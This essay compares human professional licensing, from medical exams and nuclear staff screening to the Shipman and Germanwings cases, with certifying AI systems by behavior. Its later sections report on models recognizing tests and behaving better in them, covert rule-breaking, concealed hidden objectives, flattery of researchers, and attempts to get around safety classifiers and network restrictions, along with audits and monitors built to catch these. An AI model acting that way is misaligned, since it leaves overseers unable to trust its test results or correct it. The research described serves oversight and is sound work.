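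In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied similar inferences across 79 kinds of tasks. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and revised their estimate. The researchers used 18,972 such cases to build a statistical model of how people generalize, and used it to test how well people's expectations fit eight language models. They scored the fit for users with different tolerances for risk.

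For a user willing to rely on an answer with 50 percent confidence, GPT-4 fit people's expectations best, scoring 0.569. For a user who demanded 99 percent confidence, it fit worst of the eight models, because its good answers led people to trust it where it was wrong. The scores at 99 percent were close, with GPT-4 at 0.379 and the others between 0.381 and 0.392, so the ranking deserves less weight than the individual failures. Llama-2 70B correctly answered a question about Hume's moral philosophy, then failed to identify which of two short scenarios was clearly wrong, a stabbing or a parent taking away a child's games. Most people would expect anyone who understood the first question to find the second trivial.

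Professional examiners have more evidence than Vafa and colleagues' participants, who saw one answer at a time. A reactor operator's examiners have hours of written work and simulator scenarios. But more evidence helps only if examiners are willing to drop the assumption that different abilities rise and fall together. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people kept expecting this of an AI even after seeing evidence against it. All of these experiments used models that are now several generations old. They are still good evidence about how people reason, but they can't show how uneven current models' abilities are.

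### AI systems on medical examinations

Language models now score very highly on medical licensing examinations. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports that four models released in 2025 scored between 95.6 percent (Grok-4) and 97.2 percent (Gemini 2.5 Pro) on 793 questions from the Japanese national examination, with no significant differences between them. Gemini's accuracy fell as the questions got harder, from 98.4 percent on easy questions to 93.2 percent on difficult ones. In this respect it was more like a human candidate than ChatGPT 3.5 had been in mathematics, although it still missed a few easy questions.

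Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether such scores depend on familiar patterns of answers. They replaced the correct option in multiple-choice medical questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of the questions. All six models did worse on the altered versions. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 93 to 84 percent, o3-mini from 96 to 79 percent, and Llama-3.3-70B from 81 to 43 percent. The other three lost 26 to 37 percentage points.

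Bedi and colleagues read the drops as a sign that the models relied on pattern matching. This is plausible for the largest drops, but the altered questions are also harder for a reason that has little to do with patterns, because the candidate must be confident enough to reject every specific answer. No doctors took the altered test, so the study can't show how much of the drop is specific to machines. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models built to reason at length before answering, held up best. Developers have since released many more models of that type, so the result is now mainly of historical interest, though the method would still be useful for checking a new candidate.

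The more recent *MentalHospital* (2026) compared 12 models, 8 experts and 14 medical trainees in simulated psychiatric consultations, a task closer to clinical work. On five objective measures of competence, the strongest of the specialized medical models scored on average 27 percentage points below the trainees and 37 below the experts. The experts also interviewed patients more professionally. Yet the best models were rated higher than the experts for diagnostic rigor, appropriate treatment and expressed empathy (2.16 versus 1.22 for empathy).

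The empathy ratings complicate Sifakis's argument, because empathy is one of the traits he says machines lack. He could fairly answer that the ratings measured empathetic language, not concern for the patient. But the examiners of a human doctor face the same difficulty, and they infer concern from kind words because of what they believe about people in general. The competence results are easier to interpret. A human this good at choosing treatments would probably also know how to conduct the interview, but the models' abilities don't go together in the same way.

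Medical knowledge also doesn't guarantee that patients benefit from it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized study in which the models knew the relevant medicine, but people who consulted them did no better than people without that help. This may be partly because the users described their problems poorly. But drawing the right information out of a confused patient is part of a doctor's job, and a written examination can leave this skill out only because doctors usually learn it through medical training and ordinary human conversation.

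### Building a prior for machines

People who want to certify AI by its behavior have a good reply to much of this. Language models learn from human writing and plausibly pick up many human concepts from it, so there is no reason to treat one as a mind drawn at random from all possible minds. Yudkowsky attributes the resemblance between people to common descent, but learning from human text can also produce a resemblance. It therefore seems wrong to assume that a current model has none of the traits on Sifakis's list.

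A model probably resembles people more in some traits than in others. Human writing contains a lot of information about what people consider dangerous or cruel, and a model can learn those concepts from it. The model may not also acquire a motive to avoid danger and cruelty, since a person can understand cruelty and still be cruel. It is even less certain to acquire a fear of injury, because in people that fear depends on having a body that can be hurt. When examiners let a new driver onto the road alone, they rely on the driver having these motives at least as much as on the driver understanding the concepts.

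Researchers could also study the machines until they have a prior based on evidence. The profiles that *Machine Psychometrics* recommends could supply some of that evidence, if the measurements stay stable when researchers reword the prompts, change the tools or repeat the test later. Researchers would also have to check what each test measures, so that a test for sycophancy doesn't just pick up politeness. The questionnaire results suggest that such a profile should rely on what models do, because their descriptions of themselves are a poor guide.

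For autonomous vehicles, Koopman suggests treating a rigorous engineering process as the machine's equivalent of being 16, which would give examiners grounds for confidence before the road test. He also accepts that machines might avoid some common human failings, such as driving while drunk or distracted. Examiners could therefore have more prior confidence in machines than in people in some respects and less in others, and a single number would not show this difference.

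Bayes' rule doesn't require a prior to come from kinship, so this approach can work in principle, but in practice it needs a lot of evidence. Raising a prior of 10 percent to 50 percent means multiplying the odds by 9, and raising it to the 99 percent assumed for people means multiplying them by 891. The evidence may also go out of date. Next year's student drivers will be much like this year's, but a developer can change a model's dispositions with an update, and researchers would then have to show that what they learned about the old version still holds for the new one.

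## How licensing screens for character and fitness

Nobody has formally defined the motives a professional should have, but licensing authorities look for signs of them in a candidate's past conduct and reputation. They also check for illness, addiction and exhaustion, which can make a well-meaning person dangerous.

The legal profession screens for character most openly. Every American jurisdiction has character and fitness requirements for new lawyers, as *What Can State Medical Boards Do to Effectively Address Serious Ethical Violations?* notes. Applicants typically disclose arrests, debts and academic discipline, and name people who can vouch for them. Bar examiners may treat a lie about an old offense as more serious than the offense, because the lie is recent evidence of dishonesty. The article urges medical boards to ask applicants about discipline during medical school and to have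 them sign a waiver so the boards can verify the answers.

Some medical schools do their own screening of students. According to *Causes and characteristics of medical student referrals to a professional behaviour board*, Dutch schools define professional behavior as observable behavior that reveals a doctor's norms and values. At Leiden, teachers, hospital staff and fellow students can refer a student to a board of six physicians, a midwife and a psychologist. The board may advise the student to seek psychological help or suspend their studies. It infers the student's values from how they treat other people and handle their work.

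### Checks on nuclear plant workers

American nuclear plants have some of the most detailed checks. Under the eCFR's *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants*, known as 10 CFR 73.56, a plant's owner needs "high assurance" that anyone with unescorted access is "trustworthy and reliable" and does not pose an unreasonable risk of sabotage. The rule lists the evidence that the owner must collect about a new applicant:

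1. With the applicant's written consent, the owner confirms the applicant's identity and asks about up to three years of employment.
2. The owner reviews the applicant's criminal record and full credit history.
3. The owner asks referees about the applicant's reputation. Close relatives and members of the household cannot be referees.
4. The applicant takes a standardized psychological test. A psychologist or psychiatrist interviews anyone whose scores cross preset thresholds, and interviews reactor operators whatever their scores.
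5. A reviewing official weighs all the evidence and decides whether to grant access.

The checks continue after the person starts work. Workers must learn to recognize worrying behavior in their colleagues, pass an examination on it, and report what they see. They must also report their own arrests. For reactor operators, the plant's owner repeats the criminal and credit checks at least every three years and the psychological assessment at least every five.

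A separate set of rules, 10 CFR Part 26, covers fitness for duty. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Behavioral observation* (2008) requires trained observers to watch for signs of drug use, drinking on duty and fatigue. Plants also give workers random drug and alcohol tests, enough each year to equal half the number of workers.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) reports that 25 to 30 percent of drug-testing violations each year are identified attempts to cheat the test, usually by substituting a sample such as synthetic urine. This figure leaves out attempts that succeeded. Workers normally provide urine in private, but a collector can watch them give saliva, so the agency proposes letting plants test saliva in all cases.

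The same proposal would end repeat credit checks, which in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's experience add little to criminal record updates and observation by colleagues. It would also halve random testing for most plant employees, because they have tested positive less often than contractors in about 35 years of data. Licensed operators would still be tested at the current rate. The proposal would end psychological assessments at plants whose owners can show that saboteurs have no achievable target, even if no guard or operator intervenes. The agency would therefore base its checks on both how often a group has caused trouble and how much damage one person could do.

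It is hard to tell how much sabotage these checks prevent, because a plant that screened out every saboteur would have the same clean record as a plant where no saboteur ever applied.

### Student conduct and later discipline

Researchers have better evidence about doctors, because medical boards publish their disciplinary actions and some medical schools keep old student files. *Disciplinary Action by Medical Boards and Prior Behavior in Medical School* (Papadakis, Teherani and colleagues, 2005) compared 235 doctors whom state boards had disciplined between 1990 and 2003 with 469 who had no disciplinary record. Both groups had graduated from the same three American medical schools in about the same years. Researchers who did not know which doctors had been disciplined collected negative comments about behavior from the student files, and at least two investigators rated how serious the comments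 were.

The files recorded unprofessional behavior for 92 of the disciplined doctors (39.1 percent) and 90 of the others (19.2 percent). After adjustment for sex, specialty, admission test scores and failed courses, students with recorded unprofessional behavior had 3.0 times the odds of later discipline (95 percent confidence interval 1.9 to 4.8). The link was strongest for students whose files repeatedly described irresponsibility, such as unreliable attendance at clinic. Their odds ratio was 8.5, but this estimate is based on only 24 students and has a confidence interval from 1.8 to 40.1.

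In a similar analysis, scores on the first licensing examination were not clearly associated with discipline, although many of the doctors' scores were missing. Comments about conduct therefore seem to provide information that examination scores do not.

A screen based on these files would still have missed 143 of the 235 disciplined doctors, or 61 percent, and flagged many students who never got into trouble. Papadakis and colleagues cite a national discipline rate of 0.3 percent, or 300 of every 100,000 doctors a year, from a summary of board actions in 2003. The screen would flag about 117 of those 300 and about 19,100 of the other 99,700, so only about 1 in 160 flagged doctors would face discipline that year. Even if boards disciplined a different 0.3 percent of doctors every year for 30 years, about five in six flagged doctors would never face discipline.

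Papadakis cautioned in *Medical student behavior a sign of things to come* that a retrospective study like this doesn't predict what current students will do. The study also covers more than harmful intent. The boards' reasons for discipline included drug and alcohol use, negligence and poor record-keeping, none of which requires wishing a patient harm.

### Harold Shipman

Harold Shipman was an English family doctor who murdered patients for more than two decades, mostly by injecting them with heroin, known medically as diamorphine. A public inquiry identified 215 victims and estimated the total at about 250.

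In 1976 a court convicted Shipman of forging prescriptions to obtain pethidine, an opioid to which he was addicted. The General Medical Council, which registers British doctors, sent him a warning letter but let him keep working as a doctor, and the next year he joined a practice in Hyde, near Manchester. A stricter council might have ended his career then, but the conviction was evidence of addiction and dishonesty, and very few doctors who steal drugs go on to murder their patients.

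Most of Shipman's victims were elderly. He could certify their deaths as natural himself, and relatives generally believed him. Cremation required a second doctor's signature, but that doctor usually relied on Shipman's account. In March 1998 Linda Reynolds, a doctor at a nearby practice, told the coroner that too many of Shipman's patients were dying. The police closed their investigation without checking whether he had a criminal record. Shipman then killed three more people. The last was Kathleen Grundy. He had forged her will in his favor, and her daughter, a solicitor, became suspicious of it. In January 2000 a jury convicted him of 15 murders.

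Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, examined whether death statistics could have exposed him sooner. Their method updates a comparison between two hypotheses as deaths occur. In a simple version, the first hypothesis is that a doctor's patients die at the expected rate, given their age and sex, and the second is that they die at twice that rate. If E deaths were expected and O occurred, the record is 2^O e^−E times as likely under the second hypothesis as under the first. The logarithm of this ratio is a running score:

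S = O ln 2 − E.

An alarm might go off when S reaches ln 99, or about 4.6. If a doctor's patients die at the expected rate, the chance of ever setting off the alarm is at most 1 in 99, however long the monitoring lasts. Suppose 10 of a doctor's patients are expected to die each year. If 10 die each year, S falls by about 3.1 a year. If 15 die, S rises by 0.4 a year and sets off the alarm in the twelfth year. If 20 die, the alarm goes off in the second year.

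Spiegelhalter and colleagues found that the test could have raised an alarm about Shipman in 1985 or in 1997, depending on the data source and the death rates used for comparison. He killed most of his known victims between those dates, so these technical choices could have determined whether many of them lived.

The alarm would not have proved murder, because a doctor can have a high death rate for innocent reasons, such as looking after many nursing home residents. If 30,000 ordinary doctors were monitored, up to about 300 might set off a false alarm, and someone would have to investigate each one. A long good record can also delay detection, because the score may be far below zero when a doctor starts to do harm. *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts* (2000) describes a related method for detecting changes in performance, which handles this problem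 by never letting the score fall below zero.

### Germanwings flight 9525

On March 24, 2015, Andreas Lubitz was co-piloting a Germanwings airliner from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. When the captain left the cockpit, Lubitz locked him out and set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. The captain couldn't break down the door, which was reinforced to keep out hijackers. The airliner hit a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

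The aviation authorities knew that Lubitz had suffered from severe depression during his training. From 2009 his medical certificate carried a note that it would become invalid if the depression returned. Aviation doctors examined him every year and renewed the certificate, most recently in July 2014.

According to the BEA, the French agency that investigated the crash, Lubitz's symptoms returned that December. He consulted several private doctors, one of whom recommended psychiatric hospital treatment two weeks before the crash. None of them alerted the airline or the aviation authorities, and he did not give Germanwings all his sick notes. German doctors could break confidentiality to prevent serious danger, but the BEA found that they lacked clear guidance on when to do so.

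A pilot who reported a relapse could lose his license and his income. That gave Lubitz a reason to hide the information his medical examiners most needed, even though fear of losing a career is supposed to make professionals behave well.

Within days, the European Union's aviation regulator recommended that airlines always keep two people in the cockpit. In 2016 it let each airline decide whether to do this. Since February 2021, European airlines have had to arrange a psychological assessment of pilots before they start flying for them. Airlines must also give pilots access to a support program, usually run with the help of other pilots, where they can discuss problems early.

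An assessment at hiring might not have stopped Lubitz, who relapsed after he joined the airline. The support program more directly addresses his reason for hiding the relapse. Researchers may never be able to show statistically that these changes prevent deliberate crashes, because too few pilots have tried to cause one.

### Why weak screening is usually enough

*Empirical findings of fitness-for-duty evaluations* reports that about 2.5 percent of British doctors were referred over their fitness to practice in 2009, and that about half of the referrals proved minor or insignificant. Doctors who set out to kill are far rarer. Airlines have flown hundreds of millions of flights in recent decades, and investigators have attributed only a handful of crashes in that time to a pilot's deliberate act, though a few other cases are disputed.

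Suppose that 1 in 100,000 candidates intends serious harm, and that a screen detects them as well as the medical school files predicted which doctors would later face discipline. Rejecting everyone it flagged would exclude about a fifth of all candidates but lower the rate among the rest only to about 0.75 in 100,000. Nearly all the safety would come from how rare such people already are. If one candidate in ten intended serious harm, a rate human licensing has never had to deal with, the same screen would leave a rate of nearly 8 percent.

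How much harm one person can do also matters. Shipman killed his patients one at a time, and Lubitz could kill only the people on his aircraft and anyone it hit. Neither man could make thousands of other doctors or pilots do the same. Reactor sabotage could affect far more people, which helps explain why nuclear operators are screened more closely than most doctors.

### A base rate for AI

A regulator would need evidence that harmful aims are just as rare among AI systems to rely on equally weak screening for them. It could get that evidence by checking how many models have such aims. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independently trained models are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. If all n are harmless, setting this chance to 5 percent gives an upper limit for p of roughly 3/n. Twenty harmless models would therefore rule out only rates above about 14 percent, and ruling out a rate of 1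 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 models. Copies of one model don't count as separate candidates, and models from the same developer may share too much training to count as independent.

Developers could build a larger sample by repeating a training method on many small models and counting how many acquire harmful aims. This would give a base rate for that method, which might be more useful than a rate for AI in general. But small models might not behave like large ones, and examiners would need a reliable way to recognize a harmful aim. Researchers can test the examiners by training some models to have hidden aims and checking how many the examiners find. This would measure how good the screen is, but not how often such aims arise by accident.

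Supporters of behavioral certification can point out that developers train their models to behave well and can keep a complete record of the training. No background investigator knows that much about a reactor operator's upbringing. This could justify more initial trust in a well-documented model. But a developer that vouches for its own product has an interest in the result, like the close relatives whom the nuclear rule excludes as character references. An independent examiner would need access to the training records and would need to know which features of them predict harmful behavior.

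A regulator without a reliable base rate could still limit how much damage any one system can do. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's plan to drop psychological assessments follows similar reasoning, but it would apply only to plants whose owners first show that a saboteur has no achievable target. An AI developer seeking similar leniency would have to show that its system could do little harm even with the worst motives.

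## Examinees that can tell a test from real work

A regulator who relies on an examination assumes that candidates will behave at work much as they did in the examination. If a candidate behaves well only when an examiner is present, passing does not show how they will behave afterwards.

People behave more carefully when an examiner is watching. Most drivers probably check their mirrors more often during a driving test than a year later. Leonard and Masatu reported in 2006 that doctors in Tanzania worked more thoroughly than usual when researchers began observing their consultations, but returned to their usual standard after ten to fifteen patients.

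The Tanzanian result also suggests why licensing can tolerate some difference between how people behave on a test and how they behave at work. Keeping up an act takes effort, and a surgeon would have to do it through five years of residency, in front of nurses and fellow residents who see the surgeon tired and annoyed. Some people manage it, as Harold Shipman did for more than two decades, but they are rare. A machine doesn't get tired in this way, so if its behavior depends on signs of a test, it can go on behaving differently on tests indefinitely.

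Starting with the 2009 model year, Volkswagen's American diesel cars had software that recognized a laboratory emissions test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel. During the test, the emissions controls worked fully and the cars met the limit for nitrogen oxides. On the road, the software turned the controls down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

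Regulators had certified the cars on observed performance, and their measurements were accurate. Repeating the laboratory test would have produced the same result. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by attaching portable instruments to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. The road measurements showed that something was wrong, but not whether the cause was a fault or a deception. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and took more than a year to admit that it had designed the software to behave differently during tests.

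Engineers had written the rule that the cars followed, so the cars had no aims of their own. An AI system might acquire a similar rule during training without anyone intending it, and then no engineer could confess to writing it.

### Why identical answers cannot separate different aims

Suppose two AI systems give identical answers on an exam, but one follows the rules everywhere and the other follows them only when it finds signs of a test. No marking scheme based on the answers alone can distinguish them. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, calls this normative indistinguishability and states it as a theorem.

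In the theorem, an alignment hypothesis θ describes how a system would behave in every possible history of interaction. Its policy, π_θ(a | h, z), gives the probability of action a after history h, when the system also sees a signal z that is correlated with being in a test. The theorem makes three assumptions:

1. The evaluator observes behavior only in a finite set of histories, H_E.
2. The possible hypotheses include some whose policies can depend on z.
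3. Two different hypotheses, θ and θ′, produce the same behavior within H_E and different behavior outside it.

It follows that no test confined to H_E can determine from behavior alone whether θ or θ′ is true. The proof writes out the probability of a tested history, where oᵢ is the evaluator's i-th input and aᵢ is the system's reply:

P_θ(h) = ∫ P(z | E) ∏ᵢ P(oᵢ | hᵢ₋₁) π_θ(aᵢ | hᵢ₋₁, oᵢ, z) dz.

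The two policies agree on every tested history and on every signal that can occur in the test. Replacing θ with θ′ therefore doesn't change the formula's value, and each possible set of results has the same probability under both policies.

The conclusion depends almost entirely on the third assumption, which grants that two such systems exist. It would hold even if neither system looked for signs of a test, because a finite test always leaves some situations untried. It also applies to people. A kind surgeon and a callous one who wants to keep the job could give a medical board identical answers. The board in effect relies on callous surgeons being much less common than kind ones. The theorem doesn't establish how common the corresponding AI systems are. It shows that a test result can't change the relative odds of θ and θ′, so an examiner needs either a prior that favors one of them or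 evidence from outside the test. Santos-Grueiro presents the result as conditional and accepts that tests can still find failures and measure how a system behaves in the situations they cover.

A simulation in the paper shows how large the hidden difference can be. A program has to reach a goal on a 10-by-10 grid without falling into lava. The bridge across the lava has guardrails in all 1,000 test layouts, but only half the time in deployment. One program is always cautious around the lava, while another takes a risky shortcut when it detects too few guardrails. Over 100,000 runs, the cautious program failed 0.009 percent of the time in the test, and the other failed 0.008 percent of the time. In deployment, the cautious program failed 0.024 percent of the time, and the other failed 48.4 percent of the time. Santos-Grueiro designed the second program to behave this way, so the simulation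 doesn't show how often training produces such systems.

The paper also gives a bound that examiners could use. Let I be the mutual information between the signals a system sees and the setting it is in, a measure of how much those signals reveal about whether it is being tested. If a test and real work are equally likely beforehand, the probability of any action can differ between them by at most √(2I), with I in nats. If a system's only clue lets it guess the setting correctly 55 percent of the time, I is about 0.005 and the probability of any action can differ by at most about 10 percentage points. If the system can always tell, I is about 0.69 and the bound is greater than 1, so it sets no limit.

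Making tests more realistic therefore limits how differently a system can behave in tests and in real work, whatever its aims. But the bound applies to the average over all uses. A situation that no test can imitate barely changes I if it occurs once in 10,000 uses, yet it may be where bad conduct would do the most harm.

### How often models recognize tests

A model with evaluation awareness can tell that it is in a test. Researchers measure this by asking the model whether it is being tested, searching its written reasoning for remarks about tests, or looking for signs of this awareness in its activations, the internal numbers it computes while producing an answer. The three methods can give very different results.

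*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. When the institute asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified evaluations 12.5 percent of the time, and its successor, Opus 4.6, did so 45.5 percent of the time. The rate at which the models mentioned being in a test without being asked fell from 11.0 to 2.3 percent. An examiner who read only these unprompted remarks would have concluded that awareness was falling. The question may have prompted the models to consider the possibility for the first time, so the higher figures could overstate their awareness during the interaction.

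Training can have the side effect of making models more aware that they are being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deception, reported on training meant to stop models from acting covertly, for example by secretly breaking rules or withholding information. In OpenAI's o3, the rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13 to 0.4 percent. But the training also made models more likely to reason about being in a test, so some of the improvement may have come from models recognizing tests and behaving better in them. Awareness of being tested also rose during ordinary training meant only to make models more capable.

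Developers now report on the problem in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. In 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models. It described Mythos 5's rates of evaluation awareness as "significant, and not always verbalized". Donnelly and colleagues write that OpenAI's 2026 system card also reports how often a model mentions being in a test, and they point out that such rates give only a lower limit on awareness.

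The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts helped to prepare, concludes that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, note that an outside examiner declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being in a test so often that the results would be unreliable.

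Heidari and colleagues also built probes for six models whose weights are public. A probe is a simple formula that scores whether a model's activations are more typical of a test or of ordinary use. For every model, the best probe separated test prompts from real users' prompts with a score above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers gave no hint of test awareness, and the probe scores hardly predicted which answers gave one. The test prompts came from benchmarks, so the probes may have partly detected the style of those prompts rather than anything like a belief that the model was being tested.

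### Whether recognition changes conduct

Recognizing a test isn't misconduct. Human candidates always know when they are being examined. If a model identifies a question as artificial but responds as it would have anyway, the result is still valid. To find out whether awareness of being tested affects conduct, researchers have to vary that awareness while keeping the task the same.

In their study, OpenAI and Apollo Research edited the models' reasoning. Models acted covertly less often when their reasoning treated the situation as a test, and more often when the researchers removed such statements. The test results therefore made those models' ordinary conduct look somewhat better than it was.

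Other experiments have had mixed results. According to Donnelly and colleagues, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) changed models' test awareness by steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to a model's activations as it runs. This changed safety-related behavior, but the size and even the direction of the effect varied between models. Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that inserting or removing remarks about being in a test had at most small effects on the answers of several open models. By contrast, Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) found that training models on information about how evaluations work could make them score as safer, even when they never mentioned being in a test.

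*Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a similar experiment on this leading model. When Anthropic suppressed patterns linked to test awareness, the model cooperated more with harmful requests, but deception and power-seeking changed little. It still showed misaligned behavior less often than two earlier Claude models that had not been steered. However, Heidari and colleagues found that strong steering could make a model return empty answers, so a change in behavior may partly reflect damage to the model.

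*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) suggests that a model may behave differently in tests because it is trying to give researchers what they seem to expect, not because it has a hidden plan. Steering the open model GPT-OSS-20b with features related to sycophancy raised its evaluation awareness about as much as steering it with features related to scheming. If so, a test could make a model look worse than it is, for instance when the scenario seems to invite bad behavior. Whether the model is scheming or trying to please, its score is weaker evidence of its ordinary conduct than it appears. Because these effects vary so much, an examiner would have to measure them separately for each model.

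### Realistic tests and observation at work

Supporters of behavioral certification may answer that examiners can change the examination. After the Volkswagen scandal, the European Union began requiring emissions tests on the road as well as in the laboratory. Medical researchers sometimes send actors to doctors who have agreed to take part but don't know which patients are real. Examiners of AI could likewise build tests from records of real requests and mix those tests with ordinary work.

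An experiment by Donnelly and colleagues suggests that a licensing board's usual written exam would be a poor starting point for assessing an AI model, because it is one of the easiest kinds of test for a model to recognize. They trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it classified a prompt as a test, and to stop mentioning tests in its reasoning. The model added the symbol to 99.7 percent of its answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, but to only 5.0 percent of its answers to a set of harmful requests. It may have recognized the format of a question more readily than its purpose.

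Examiners can also watch the system at work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes how the company monitored the model during internal use. The monitors caught occasional attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01 percent of the outputs they checked. In these attempts the model was trying to finish the user's task, and the monitors found no sign of it evading oversight or deliberately underperforming.

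This is better evidence about real work than any examination could provide, but it has gaps. A rate just under 0.01 percent would still mean almost 100 incidents per million outputs. Monitors can count only the incidents they detect, and here the developer was monitoring its own product. A model might also behave differently if it could tell that someone was monitoring it. Monitoring can't show in advance whether a system is safe to use, although a developer can start with uses where mistakes do little harm.

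### Looking inside the candidate

Unlike medical boards, examiners of AI systems can also record every activation while the model answers, alter some of them, and rerun the question from the same starting point. Santos-Grueiro's theorem doesn't apply to this evidence, because it covers only what an examiner can learn from behavior. The paper warns, though, that researchers still can't reliably show that an internal feature corresponds to alignment rather than a superficial habit.

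Donnelly and colleagues used the § symbol to check whether three kinds of inspection could detect a model's silent recognition of a test. On the same scale, where 0.5 is guesswork, the best versions had these median scores across four sets of prompts:

| Method | How it works | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | A simple formula scores the activations | 0.66 |
| Jacobian lens | A calculation translates activations into words the model is inclined to produce | 0.72 |
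| Activation oracle | A second model answers questions about the activations | 0.63 |

On one of the four sets, none of these did clearly better than chance. The researchers tested only one model, and its use of the symbol may not perfectly match what it recognized. Still, a certifier couldn't rely on scores like these to decide whether a model had mistaken its examination for real work.

### Audits of models with hidden objectives

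Researchers have also tested examiners by giving them a model with a secret they had planted. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the automated scoring system that developers use to train models, and to conceal this objective. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only send prompts and read the replies, did not. This supports giving examiners access to more than a model's behavior, although one model and four teams are not much evidence.

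Later work complicates this picture. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, covering 14 hidden behaviors such as flattering users or favoring Russian interests in policy discussions, and trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined every model 16 times with each set of tools and made up to ten guesses each time. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

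The investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of audits using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0 percent with the best tool. That tool needed no access to the audited model's internals. It had another model write many varied openings for the audited model to continue as plain text. Tools that inspected or altered activations helped with some models and hurt with others, and none did as well overall as the best tools that used only inputs and outputs. One reason was that the investigator often failed to interpret useful evidence it already had. A more capable investigator might do better with the same tools.

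One of the hidden behaviors resembled the way a candidate performs for an examiner. The model gave only positive feedback to people who said they were researchers at Anthropic, and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely discovered this through conversation, and the tools for inspecting activations didn't help. It succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on two versions of the model when it used a tool that had the model write the user's side of the conversation. The model invented users who worked at Anthropic, so the investigator knew what to try next.

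Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3 percent of audits on the easiest group of models and 22.2 percent on the hardest. Nobody knows which group a naturally misaligned model would resemble, so it is hard to say which figure a regulator should use. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that behaviors added by narrow training are easier to find than ones that develop gradually. But *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that retraining a small part of a model on a fixed set of examples can reveal hidden behaviors, even when the auditor doesn't know what triggers them. So far the method has worked in controlled settings, and researchers have yet to compare it properly with other kinds of audit.

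A certifier would also need to know how often an audit wrongly flags a model that is hiding nothing. AuditBench can't provide this rate, because every model in it has a planted behavior. Even if there were no false positives, a clean audit would be only moderately reassuring. If an examiner began with a 10 percent chance that a model was hiding something, a clean audit at the best tool's 58 percent success rate would lower that chance to about 4.5 percent. At the hardest group's rate of 22.2 percent, it would still be about 8 percent.

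## Supervised practice and limits on one professional's authority

Even a good examination result and a clean background check leave some doubt about a candidate. Hospitals and airlines therefore grant authority in steps, so that someone else can still correct a beginner's mistakes. Fully authorized professionals still work with colleagues and machines that limit the harm one person can do.

### How surgeons gain independence

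American surgical residents log at least 850 major operations, according to the ACGME (2026), the council that accredits residency programs. They log at least 250 before their third year and 200 as chief residents. In at least 25, they lead a junior colleague through the operation.

Medical educators use the word entrustment for a supervisor's decision to let a trainee do a given task with less supervision. In 2005 the Dutch researcher Olle ten Cate proposed organizing these decisions around entrustable professional activities, or EPAs. An EPA is a piece of real work, such as managing patients with cataract, that a supervisor can hand over completely once the trainee is competent. In *The recommended description of an entrustable professional activity*, ten Cate and Taylor (2020) describe five levels:

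1. The trainee may watch but not do the task.
2. The trainee does the task with a supervisor in the room.
3. The trainee does the task while a supervisor stays nearby, ready to come quickly.
4. The trainee works unsupervised.
5. The trainee supervises more junior trainees.

A resident can be at level 4 for one activity and level 2 for another. In a gallbladder example from the American Board of Surgery (2023), a resident who still needs direct supervision can describe the view of the anatomy that makes it safe to cut, but can't reliably get that view during an operation. A resident who is ready for practice can operate on essentially all patients and recognizes when to depart from the plan. *Experience With EPAs During the Year of Progressive Engagement* (2025) reports that American surgery programs began assessing residents this way in July 2023, ahead of a board requirement for 2028 applicants.

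Entrustment differs from marking an examination because the supervisor has to predict what the trainee will do when nobody is there to step in. ten Cate and Chen (2020), in *The ingredients of a rich entrustment decision*, reviewed 13 publications on how supervisors make this prediction, and found five qualities that they weigh:

| Quality | What supervisors look for |
|---|---|
| Capability | Skill at the task in varied circumstances |
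| Reliability | Conscientious, predictable work |
| Integrity | Honesty, and decisions made out of concern for the patient |
| Humility | Knowing one's limits and asking for help |
| Agency | Acting on problems before someone else points them out |

This definition of integrity includes a motive, so supervisors judge motives, though informally, from months of shared work and from what colleagues tell them. The studies, mostly interviews, show what supervisors consider important, but not whether trainees with these qualities later harm fewer patients.

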